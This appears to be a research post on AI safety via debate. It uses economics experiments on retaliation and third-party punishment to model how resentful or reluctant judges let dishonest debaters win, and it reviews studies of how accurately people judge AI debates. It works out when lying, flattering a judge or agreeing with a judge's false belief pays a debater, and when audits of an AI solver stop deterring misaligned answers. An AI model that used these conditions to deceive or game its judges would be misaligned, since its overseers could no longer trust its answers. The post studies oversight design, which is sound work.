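- If the buyer's ψ is above 0.02 and the seller's is below 1.27, no equilibrium has the buyer telling the truth. The buyer can tell a small lie and threaten to refuse, and the seller stays silent.
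- If the seller's ψ is above 1.27, the seller would challenge even at a loss, so honesty is again an equilibrium. If the buyer's ψ is also above about 0.73, there are other equilibria in which the buyer sometimes lies.

Fehr and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every mechanism of this type whose price depends on the good's value. For each one, there is some distribution of ψ, the same for buyers and sellers, under which buyers sometimes lie in every equilibrium. The proof pairs a buyer who is vengeful enough to refuse with a seller who isn't vengeful enough to challenge anyway. It doesn't show that every real population contains enough such pairs to matter.

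The model also predicts fewer challenges than sellers made in the main experiment. They challenged about a fifth of small lies, but the model predicts none if sellers know that the buyer would refuse. An earlier version of the analysis drops the assumption that players know each other's ψ. A buyer who cares only about money can then lie and pass for a vengeful one, and sellers who can't tell the two apart sometimes risk a challenge.

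### Were the buyers confused?

Refusing after a small lie costs buyers little, and people make less costly mistakes more often. Random error could therefore explain why buyers refused more often after smaller lies. But as Fehr and colleagues point out, if errors are equally likely in both directions, buyers should still accept, the better-paid option, at least half the time. Buyers refused 56 of 64 counter-offers (88%) after small lies, compared with about 80% after lies of all sizes.

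Careless buyers should also have made the opposite mistake of accepting a counter-offer after a seller challenged a true report. Accepting would have cost the buyer only 5, yet buyers refused all eight of these counter-offers.

Buyers might instead have systematically misunderstood the game. To check this, Fehr and colleagues gave another 80 participants much more training. The instructions explained the other side's financial incentives as well as the participant's own. Everyone then played six practice rounds, three of them for money, against a computer that followed the theory's predictions, before playing ten rounds against people.

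The training raised the share of rounds in which sellers chose high effort from 57% to 78%, and reduced small lies from 57% of reports to about 22%. After high effort, sellers challenged 72% of small lies, up from 26%. A pair's average combined earnings rose from 7 to 54.5, still below the 90 available without the mechanism. Fehr and colleagues' counts suggest that training also reduced retaliation, although they conclude that it did not. The table covers lies about a good worth 260.

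| Buyer reports | Refusing costs the buyer | Refusing costs the seller | Buyer's cost per dollar of harm | Refused, main version | Refused after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 | 745 | 2 cents | 14 of 14 | 15 of 20 |
| 220 | 35 | 725 | 5 cents | 15 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 | 55 | 705 | 8 cents | 6 of 8 | 3 of 12 |
| 100–180 | 75–155 | 605–685 | 11–26 cents | 8 of 15 | 10 of 26 |

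After the three small lies, buyers with the standard training refused 35 of 37 counter-offers, and those with extra training refused 23 of 42 (55%). Misunderstanding may therefore explain many of the original refusals. Practice against a computer may also have taught buyers to see a challenge as a routine move rather than a hostile one. Far fewer buyers lied after the extra training, so the change may also partly reflect which buyers still lied. The 55% refusal rate is close enough to one half that random error could explain it. The rate of 75% after a report of 240 is harder to explain this way, although it is based on only 20 cases and some buyers may appear more than once.

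The treatment with fines of 80 provides better evidence against random error. Refusing after a report of 100 cost these buyers 155, as in the main version, but took only 265 from the seller instead of 605. Each dollar of harm therefore cost the buyer 58 cents instead of 26. Buyers who had reported less than 200 refused only 3 of about 70 counter-offers, compared with 8 of 15 in the main version. If refusals were mistakes that depended only on the buyer's own loss, the rate should have stayed about the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because many buyers in the low-fine treatment lied intending to accept the counter-offer.

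Retaliation was also rare in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, where it cost almost the same, 60 cents per dollar. People seem willing to retaliate when it costs a few cents per dollar, but most are not when it costs around 60 cents.

### Beliefs explain the lies better than the refusals

Mistaken beliefs about sellers can't explain why a buyer who lied refuses the counter-offer. The buyer moves last, so accepting pays more whatever the buyer thinks of the seller. Consistent with this, refusals stayed just as common in the version where sellers couldn't challenge true reports.

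Beliefs do matter at the start of the game. The lies told to sellers in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues show that fear of false challenges can undermine honesty even without reciprocity. In the main experiment by Fehr and colleagues, beliefs and retaliation worked together, because buyers could expect sellers to fear a refusal.

If reciprocity drives this pattern, vengeful people should tell more small lies, because they know they would refuse a counter-offer. Two weeks before the main experiment, participants answered a 27-question survey about their inclination to punish hostile acts and reward kind ones. Fehr and colleagues compared buyers above and below the median for punishing hostile acts, adjusting for the buyers' beliefs about challenges. After high effort, the more vengeful half were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie. After low effort, the difference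 was 12.5 points and not statistically significant.

The survey supports the reciprocity explanation only indirectly, because its answers predict lies, and Fehr and colleagues didn't test whether they also predict refusals. Buyers accepted only eight counter-offers after small lies, which left too little variation to study. People who say they would take revenge may also differ in other ways, such as being less bothered by lying. Among sellers, the survey did not predict who would challenge. This fits the model, in which hardly anyone should reach the seller's threshold of 1.27, but survey answers unrelated to behaviour would give the same result.

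Some buyers may also have refused the counter-offer out of embarrassment, without wanting to hurt the seller. Accepting it amounts to admitting the lie, and they may have given up 15 to avoid that. Most buyers who faced Aghion and colleagues' mechanism accepted when refusing would have cost 45, so avoiding the admission must have been worth less than that to them. It could still have been worth 15 to many buyers in the main experiment.

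There is good evidence that many buyers were willing to pay a small price to refuse, and that they refused more often when refusing harmed the seller more relative to what it cost them. The evidence is weaker on whether they were responding to the seller's perceived unkindness, to the unequal payoffs or to something else. The distinction matters little to the seller, because each of these motives makes a challenge risky.

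### A judge with a grievance

The threshold from Fehr and colleagues is easy to adapt to debate judges, although their model does not cover them. A debate judge buys nothing and can reward or punish the debaters only through the verdict. A reciprocal judge might favour a debater who concedes points, offers compliments or agrees with the judge's opinion, and might mark down one who attacks that opinion. The drawback for the judge is a higher chance of a wrong verdict.

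Let A be what a correct verdict is worth to the judge, in pay or in peace of mind. Let R be the extra satisfaction the judge gets if the more agreeable debater wins, and h the judge's confidence that the less agreeable debater is right. Ruling for the less agreeable debater is worth hA on average, and ruling against is worth (1 − h)A + R. The judge therefore rules for the less agreeable debater only if

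h > 1/2 + R/(2A)

If R is zero, the judge sides with whoever is more likely to be right. If R is a fifth of A, the less agreeable debater wins only when the judge is more than 60% confident in that debater's answer. If R is as large as A, that debater can't win, however good their case. A judge loses least by indulging a grievance in a close case, just as the buyers lost least with small lies. A judge who receives a flat fee and cares little about accuracy has a small A, so even mild irritation could decide the verdict.

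Whether this changes the debaters' incentives depends on which answer the judge finds agreeable. Suppose the truth contradicts the judge's opinion, so whoever defends the truth is the less agreeable debater. After hearing the arguments, judges' confidence in the truth is spread evenly between 40% and 90%. Alice faces an honest Bob, who defends the truth if she doesn't. She scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

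| R as a share of A | Confidence the truth needs to win | Truth wins | Alice's average score if honest | Alice's average score if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Lying becomes the better strategy when the required confidence exceeds the median judge's confidence in the truth, which is 65% here. In general, this happens when R/A is greater than 2M − 1, where M is the median judge's confidence. For lying to be better, R has to exceed 90% of A if the evidence makes the median judge 95% confident in the truth, but only 10% of A if it makes that judge 55% confident.

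The same bias helps an honest debater when the judge's opinion is correct, because the truth then agrees with what the judge already believes. In a trial where judges start out right on most questions, reciprocity could raise their accuracy. But debaters in training would learn to lie in support of the judge's opinion when it is wrong.

Only some kinds of agreeable behaviour give a liar an advantage. An honest debater can flatter the judge as easily as a liar can, and the effects cancel out if both do it equally well. But a liar can also agree with the judge's false opinion, which an honest debater can't do. Concessions fall in between, because an honest debater can concede side issues but has to dispute the point on which the answer depends in order to expose a lie. This puts the honest debater at a disadvantage when the judge dislikes confrontation.

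A judge who rejects a correct argument out of belief bias reaches the same verdict as one who resents being contradicted, so the verdict alone can't distinguish a false belief from a grievance. Asking for confidence separately could help, much as Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate estimates of what sellers would do. A judge who gives Alice's answer a 70% chance of being correct but rules against her has some motive other than accuracy, while one who gives it 30% is just following their beliefs. Paying more for correct verdicts should also raise A and so reduce the effect of a grievance, but it wouldn't help a misinformed judge find the mistaken belief. The two causes will be harder to separate if annoyance with a debater also lowers the judge's confidence in that debater's answer.

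Even with a resentful judge, debaters wouldn't necessarily fall silent as the sellers did. A seller who let a report of 240 stand still received 175, so he had something to lose by challenging it. In a zero-sum debate, Bob loses anyway if he lets Alice's lie stand, so any chance of winning makes it worthwhile to object.

This changes if the designer adds a penalty to discourage unfounded objections. Suppose Bob loses an extra x when an objection fails, and an objection to a lie succeeds with probability s. Objecting to a lie is then better for Bob than staying silent only if s is greater than x/(2 + x). This threshold is one third for a penalty of 1 and one half for a penalty of 2. If the judge's resentment pushes Bob's chances below the threshold, he does better to stay silent, and Alice can lie unchallenged.

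## Reluctance to punish a lie

A judge who bears neither debater a grudge may still let a lie pass. In the toy debate about the software library, suppose Alice lies, Bob points to the version number, and the judge rules for Alice anyway. There are four possible reasons:

- The judge misses the lie, perhaps by misreading the version number.
- The judge doubts that it is a lie, because the number might be out of date.
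- The judge is sure that Alice lied but finds the penalty too harsh.
- The judge is sure and thinks the penalty fair, but imposing it has a cost, such as having to write a justification, deal with complaints or feel unkind.

Better evidence can help a judge who misses or doubts a lie. A judge is reluctant to punish in the strict sense only if they know that Alice lied but find the penalty too harsh or too burdensome to impose. A milder penalty or an easier way of ruling may help such a judge, but more evidence would not.

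Doubt and the harshness of a penalty can also combine to protect a liar. Suppose the judge gains B from penalising a liar, loses L from penalising an honest debater by mistake, and has confidence h that Alice lied. Penalising her is worthwhile only if hB exceeds (1 − h)L, which means h must exceed L/(L + B). If L equals B, the judge must be more than 50% confident. If a harsher penalty makes L four times B, the judge must be more than 80% confident. The judge's reluctance comes from doubt, since the judge would still penalise a proven liar, but the size of the penalty determines how much doubt is enough to spare Alice.

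### When the judge must name a winner

The effect on the debaters depends on what the judge can do instead of punishing. If the rules require a winner, even a judge who hates to see anyone lose must choose a loser, and sparing Alice means punishing Bob for exposing her lie.

Let q again be the chance that the judge upholds a justified challenge. Alice's incentives depend on q, whatever the judge's reasons. If she lies and Bob challenges, she scores −1 with probability q and +1 otherwise, so her average score is 1 − 2q. Suppose the question is so close that two honest debaters would each win half the time, for an average of 0. Alice then does better by lying whenever q is below 1/2. At q = 0.4, for example, her average from lying is +0.2. On a clear question, where an honest Alice would win almost every time, she does better by lying only if q is close to 0.

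A majority vote among several judges lowers the return to lying if q is above 1/2 and raises it if q is below 1/2, as it does when judges make mistakes.

A designer might try to compensate for a low q by deducting an extra p from a proven liar's payoff. Alice's average from lying is then 1 − q(2 + p), so lying does worse than an honest debate with even odds if q(2 + p) is greater than 1. With p = 2, this requires a q just above 1/4. But the higher penalty may itself lower q. Setting p = 2 doubles 2 + p, so it makes lying less profitable only if q falls by less than half. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.2, for example, Alice's average from lying rises from −0.2 to +0.2.

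Bob also has to be willing to challenge. If a failed challenge lowers his payoff by an extra c, his expected payoff is q − (1 − q)(1 + c) from challenging and −1 from staying silent. He therefore does better by challenging only if q exceeds c/(2 + c), the same threshold as with a resentful judge.

The designer wants this cost to deter unfounded challenges, which succeed with some probability f. That requires c/(2 + c) to be larger than f but smaller than q. If f is 10%, the cost must be above 0.22, and reluctance limits how much higher it can go:

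| Chance that the judge upholds a justified challenge | Highest cost at which Bob still challenges lies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 30% | 0.86 |
| 15% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.22 |

At the bottom of the table, any penalty for challenging that is large enough to deter unfounded challenges also deters justified ones, as happened with many sellers in the arbitration experiments. Alice's lies then go unchallenged, so she scores +1 for each one and the judge never has to decide whether to punish her.

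### Draws and graded scores

A reluctant judge who may declare a draw can spare Alice without punishing Bob. If a draw gives each debater 0, a challenged lie gives Alice −1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of −q. Compared with an honest debate at even odds, lying then benefits her only if it brings a gain larger than q from outside the debate. This gain might come from another part of her training or from an aim she has acquired. If the judge must name a winner, the outside gain only has to exceed 2q − 1.

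| Chance that the judge upholds the challenge | Outside gain above which lying pays, if the judge must name a winner | Outside gain above which lying pays, with draws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The negative figure means that Alice benefits from lying even if she loses up to 0.6 elsewhere by doing so. For a given q, allowing draws always deters lying better. However, it may also lower q, because the judge can avoid choosing a winner. If a judge upholds 80% of justified challenges when forced to choose but only 50% when draws are available, the outside gain needed to make lying worthwhile falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

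Draws also make unfounded challenges more attractive. Bob loses if he accepts a true answer, so he may object in the hope of confusing the judge into a draw. If this works 30% of the time and he loses otherwise, objecting improves his average payoff from −1 to −0.7. An extra penalty of more than about 0.43 for each objection the judge rejects would deter him. As long as a draw doesn't count as a rejection, Bob won't incur this penalty when he is right but the judge is reluctant to condemn Alice.

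With graded scores, a reluctant judge can impose part of a penalty. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, as in the 2018 variant of debate, and the judge catches every lie but never gives a score below −0.3. A debater who gains more than 0.3 from outside the debate by lying then does better than in an honest debate with even odds, where the expected score is 0. An audit that checked only whether the judge noticed lies would not reveal this problem.

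Some kinds of leniency do more harm than others. Halving all of Alice's scores halves the gap between truth and lies, and so halves the outside gain she needs to make lying worthwhile. Raising all her scores by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, unless the maximum score limits the increase. Suppose Alice deserves 0.9 for a true answer and −0.5 for a false one, and the judge adds 0.4 to both. The true answer's score can rise only to 1, while the false answer's rises to −0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1.4 to 1.1. The game is zero-sum, so any increase in Alice's score lowers Bob's by the same amount.

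### Rewards that are not zero-sum

If the debaters' scores didn't have to add up to zero, the judge could give Bob +1 for a justified challenge and leave Alice at 0. Bob would still have a reason to expose Alice's lies, but she would have little reason not to lie.

The post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule that rewards and penalises the debaters separately. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new argument as though nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gets +1 and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Scores add up over the debate, so a debater who has lied once does better to concede than to tell further lies that the opponent can refute.

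The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate may end at any time. If the loss were only 1, a false rebuttal would gain 1 point at once and lose it only if the opponent got another turn, so its average score would be positive. With a loss of 2, a false rebuttal averages 1 − 2q when the opponent always gets to reply, so q must be above 1/2 to deter it, the same threshold as when the judge must name a winner. If the debate ends before the reply a fifth of the time, q must be above 62.5%.

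A judge's reluctance to punish a lie hurts the challenger less under this rule, because an unconvincing challenge scores 0, the same as conceding. The challenger's risk is that the challenge succeeds but the challenger then loses 2 to a false counterargument. According to the post, a true refutation therefore has to be more than twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it.

Vojtěch Kovařík argued for keeping debate zero-sum, in a passage that the post quotes. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debate is otherwise even, so that a debater who points out the flaw wins 55% of the time when the judge isn't confused. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If confusion leads to a draw, pointing out the flaw raises the debater's average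 score from 0 to 0.09. If confusion makes both debaters lose, it lowers the average to −0.01, so the debater does better by keeping quiet. A designer who wants fewer draws from reluctant judges should therefore be careful about penalising both debaters for them.

The post's author agreed that this argument makes sense against penalties for unclear debates, but not that it rules out every scoring rule that isn't zero-sum. After discussion in the comments, though, the author conceded that the post gives little reason to prefer such rules. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, whether or not the scoring is zero-sum.

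### Paying to punish on someone else's behalf

Economists use games to study how often people fail to punish someone they know has done wrong. In these games, an outsider can pay to punish a person who has treated someone else badly. The outsider sees exactly what happened, so a failure to punish can't come from missing or doubting the offence.

The best-known experiments are in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004). In one, 66 students in Zurich played in groups of three. The first player had 100 points and could give up to 50 to the second, who had none. The third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first player, who lost three points for each one spent. About 60% of the third players punished transfers below 50, and they punished smaller transfers more heavily. First players who gave nothing lost 42 points on average, which left them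 with 58, more than the 50 left after an equal split.

In another experiment, with 72 participants, two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, which tripled them. When one player passed the points and the other kept them, 46% of outsiders punished the one who kept them. When both players kept their points, 21% of outsiders punished a player for it.

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared outsiders with victims in an experiment with 92 participants. Half decided how many points to give away, and the other half decided on punishment, once as victims and once as outsiders. The punishers took much less from offenders when acting as outsiders than when acting as victims. The following table scales the results to a selfish gain of 10 points.

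| Who could punish | What the selfish choice gained | What punishment took on average |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, first experiment | 10 | 8.4 |
| Outsider, when the other player had passed the points | 10 | 9.8 |
| Outsider, comparison experiment | 10 | 6.2 |
| Victim, comparison experiment | 10 | 13.6 |

On average, victims took enough points from selfish players to make selfishness unprofitable, but outsiders did not. Carpenter and Matthews make the same observation about outsiders in *Norm Enforcement*, but add that the reason may be that each group had only one. In the first experiment, two outsiders who each behaved like the average one would together have taken 84 points from a player who gave nothing, more than the 50 that player gained.

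The share of people who punish as outsiders varies. In *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response*, where a larger sample played for Japanese yen, 188 of 421 participants (44.7%) paid to punish at least once.

In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) argue that the usual experimental design exaggerates people's willingness to punish. The outsider's only choice is whether to punish, and the victim sees the result. Participants also often decide in advance how they would respond to each possible act, which may suggest to them that the experimenter expects their responses to differ between acts.

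Their own experiment removed these features. The 315 students believed they were playing with two other people, but a computer made the other players' choices. Each player had $5, and in the unfair condition one player took $4 from another, with the participant as either the victim or a witness. In the next round, with no observer, the participant could give money to the player who had taken the $4, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar removed from that player.

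Only 11 of the 65 witnesses (17%) paid to remove any money, compared with 21 of the 61 victims (34%). Two witnesses and 13 victims removed the full $4, which was enough to cancel the unfair gain. After adjustment for envy, witnesses of unfair treatment reported no more anger than witnesses of fair treatment. Any difference in how wrong witnesses and victims thought the act was did not explain the gap in punishment, so most witnesses seem to have recognised an offence and not punished it.

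Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, tested two of these criticisms. They varied how much money the outsider had, which affects envy, and whether the outsider decided in advance. Neither significantly changed punishment, which was associated with anger but not with envy. This is evidence against two of the proposed explanations for the high punishment rates in earlier studies, but it leaves open the effects of an audience and of having no option to reward.

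None of these studies can distinguish people who want the offender punished but dislike the cost from people who don't care. Debate judges don't spend their own money to rule against Alice, so they should be more willing to do it than these outsiders. But a judge who wanted to avoid trouble might choose whichever verdict needed the least explanation.

Punishing someone can harm the punisher's reputation, but this may be less of a problem for outsiders than for victims. In *Why we don’t always punish*, people did not favour victims who punished as partners, but they preferred outsiders who punished to victims who did. In a further experiment with 189 participants, people saw punitive outsiders as moral. A judge whose rulings are public might therefore be less reluctant to punish a lie than one who rules in private. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* reports that when outsiders can compensate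 a victim instead of punishing the offender, their choice depends on the reputational benefits.

Paying judges to impose penalties is a less promising way to overcome their reluctance. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 participants in which one player had $20 and could keep it all or share it equally. In some conditions, a punisher could take $5 or $10 from this player, and in others the punisher also received a bonus for doing so. According to the study, such bonuses undermine cooperation, possibly because punishers could also take money from players who had shared. In a debate, a bonus for every penalty would similarly raise both q and f, while honesty depends on the difference between them. Paying judges for correct verdicts avoids this problem if someone can check which verdicts are correct.

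### Evidence and the size of the penalty

Outsiders punish less when they are unsure what happened. *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt* (Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert, 2022) found this in all six of its studies, which varied how clear it was that someone had broken a norm and required participants to pay to punish. Part of a debate judge's apparent reluctance to punish a lie may therefore be doubt that anyone lied, which a debater can reduce by presenting clearer evidence.

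There is less evidence that people hold back because a penalty is severe. Economic models predict that the size of a sanction affects how readily people impose it, as in the calculation with L and B. *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* (Baumann and Friehe) tested this in a laboratory game in which one person could take from another and a third decided, on uncertain evidence, whether to punish. The quality of the evidence affected the chance of punishment, but neither the size of the sanction nor the amount of harm did. This counts against the worry that raising p will lower q, although laboratory sanctions are small sums of money and people may hesitate more when a penalty could get someone fired.

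The potential offenders in this experiment responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. So with human debaters, a designer might do better to raise the chance of punishment, q, than the penalty, p. AI debaters may differ, because training increases their average reward and a larger penalty changes that average directly.

### When the challenger is an AI system with costs of its own

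A larger penalty for lying may fail even if the judge never hesitates to impose it, because it can change how often anyone checks for lies. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model based on the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment. In the model, one AI system, the solver, gives answers, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer for a more thorough check, such as a debate.

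The solver earns r_A if its answer is aligned (honest and correct, for example) or if nobody audits it, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit exposes a misaligned answer. A misaligned answer also earns an extra Ω, because ordinary training can favour a plausible answer over an admission of uncertainty. The solver therefore earns more on average from an aligned answer if the audit rate times (r_A − r_M) exceeds Ω. This condition has the same form as the one for draws, with the audit rate in place of q.

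The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for a false alarm, and pays r_audit for every audit. If the solver were always honest, auditing would only cost money and the auditor would stop. The solver would then have no reason to stay honest. In equilibrium, both therefore vary their behaviour at random, at rates that leave the other indifferent:

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

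share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

The solver's penalty appears only in the first formula. Suppose Ω = 0.5, r_A = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and r_fp = 0.5.

| | Basic rewards | Harsher penalty for the solver | Higher reward for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's score when exposed | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Auditor's reward for exposing it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Audit rate | 25% | 10% | 25% |
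| Aligned answers | 60% | 60% | 76% |

The harsher penalty reduces auditing but leaves honesty unchanged. To get more aligned answers, the designer has to make auditing more rewarding or less burdensome. Systems in training may not settle at this equilibrium because it is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training.

An experiment tested this with two coding models of 7 billion parameters each. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight reward schemes based on how well they had worked so far. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples, while three comparison runs without a controller ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the solver gave wrong programs for 56.8%, compared with 84% under a fixed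 reward for correctness, but it abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment compares whole reward schemes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a harsher penalty. Automatic tests decided which programs were correct, so there was no judge who might be reluctant to punish a wrong answer.

The basic model likewise assumes that every audit ends in the right verdict. Suppose a reluctant judge upholds only a share q of the justified audits and treats the rest as false alarms. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more answers are misaligned, and the equilibrium share of misaligned answers rises to (r_fp + r_audit) / (q(r_catch + r_fp)). With the basic rewards in the table, this share is 40% if q is 1, 50% if q is 0.8, and 80% if q is 0.5. Below q = 0.4, auditing is never worthwhile and the solver always misbehaves. If changing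 the solver's score from −1 to −4 also lowered q from 1 to 0.8, the harsher penalty would reduce the share of aligned answers from 60% to 50%.

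## How accurately people judge debates

Debaters have an incentive to be honest only if judges side with the truth often enough, and several research groups have measured how often people do. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, so the judge's accuracy equals the share of debates the honest side wins. The researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single consultant, who argues for the right answer about half the time and for a wrong one otherwise.

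### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people who shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

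Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before to 70.1% after 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The 10-point gap between the final figures is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Each figure has a margin of error of at least four points, and probably more because each of the 68 judges judged many sessions. Judges with mainstream views reached 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics reached 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancy. The difference for sceptics is not significant according to the main text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01.

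Consultancy did badly because judges often believed consultants who were wrong. By the paper's count, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. About 36% of mainstream judges whose first answer was correct abandoned it after a consultancy session, compared with 13% after a debate.

The judges were overconfident in both conditions. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancy.

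Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They recruited non-experts online and balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

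In the main debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and is not clearly better than chance. These judges also started ten points below the consultancy group, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve somewhat on a second attempt.

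In a further condition, people read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after reading it, though this gain was not significant by itself. Across the two conditions, with roughly 220 people, 61.3% of judges were right after reading a debate, which is clearly better than chance. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards.

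Combining separate verdicts worked slightly better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. This is about what one would expect, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time is right 66% of the time. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could improve the training signal by discarding low-confidence verdicts. Raising the cut-off to 85% improved accuracy by only one percentage point and left 27.6% of the verdicts.

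Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialists in the relevant fields checked them. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes could therefore be errors in the answer key.

### Detective stories

The 369 human judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues each read one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the story's facts as they liked but could not invent any. Judges earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the culprit.

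Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, so their average accuracy was close to one half. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but it may instead come from differences between the stories. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in two of them, and those two may have been easier to solve.

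The rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. The estimated effects of individual devices were similar, ranging from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for padding an argument with extra text, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues screened the debates beforehand, keeping a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so unscreened rhetoric could have a smaller average effect. Debaters trained against human judges might find more effective rhetoric.

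Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the device. Of those who could, 48% had ruled for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Spotting the device may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so they may also have been more willing to call a side biased because they had ruled against it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is also only a correlation, but a designer could test whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence makes them more accurate.

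Since everyone read a debate, the experiment cannot show whether debate helped. Recchia and colleagues did compare ways of checking an AI system's answers. They tried two protocols, both simpler than debate, and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any protocol with deferring to the system. People are more likely to defer if they think the system knows more than they do. Deference does poorly in the debate experiments because the researchers make half of the answers false. If a system were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted every answer would be more accurate than one who read debates and was right 70% of the time. But accepting every answer rewards lies as much as truths, so the more accurate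 policy would give the system no incentive to be honest.

### Earlier experiments with people

OpenAI ran human debates in 2019 and mainly learned how dishonest debaters avoid being caught. Carro and colleagues report that Parrish and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 and found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with questions of this kind in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters argued by quoting passages from a story that the judges could not see. Judges who received feedback were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% with a single human consultant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that even ideal play would have led to only 92.5% accuracy. The judges differed a great deal in ability. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates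 they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

When AI systems replaced the human advocates, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and accuracy was 78% after debates and 80% after consultancy. Relative to the length of their speeches, the AI debaters used less than half as many quotations as human debaters. About 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at defending a wrong answer, which partly explains why judges did well with them.

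A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden story with better AI debaters. Rahman and colleagues report that human judges there reached up to 88% accuracy. Across all protocols, people gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, and Khan and colleagues looked for the causes. Most of the errors in debates happened because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In 25 debates and 11 consultancy sessions, the judge had misread the exchange or missed important evidence. Nine debates were hard to follow even for attentive judges. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 14 consultancy sessions, judges accepted a wrong answer although the consultant had no plausible evidence for it.

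### From accuracy to incentives

Accuracy determines how much better a debater does by telling the truth. With scores of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and judges who are right with probability a, honesty is worth 4a − 2 more than lying. The formula also holds for consultants who are right half the time and score +1 whenever the judge accepts their answer. Applied to the experiments, it gives these figures:

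| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Advantage of honesty in debate | Advantage of honesty in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 60.0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Carro and colleagues, main condition | 57.6% | 48.8% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | 84% | 74% | 1.36 | 0.96 |
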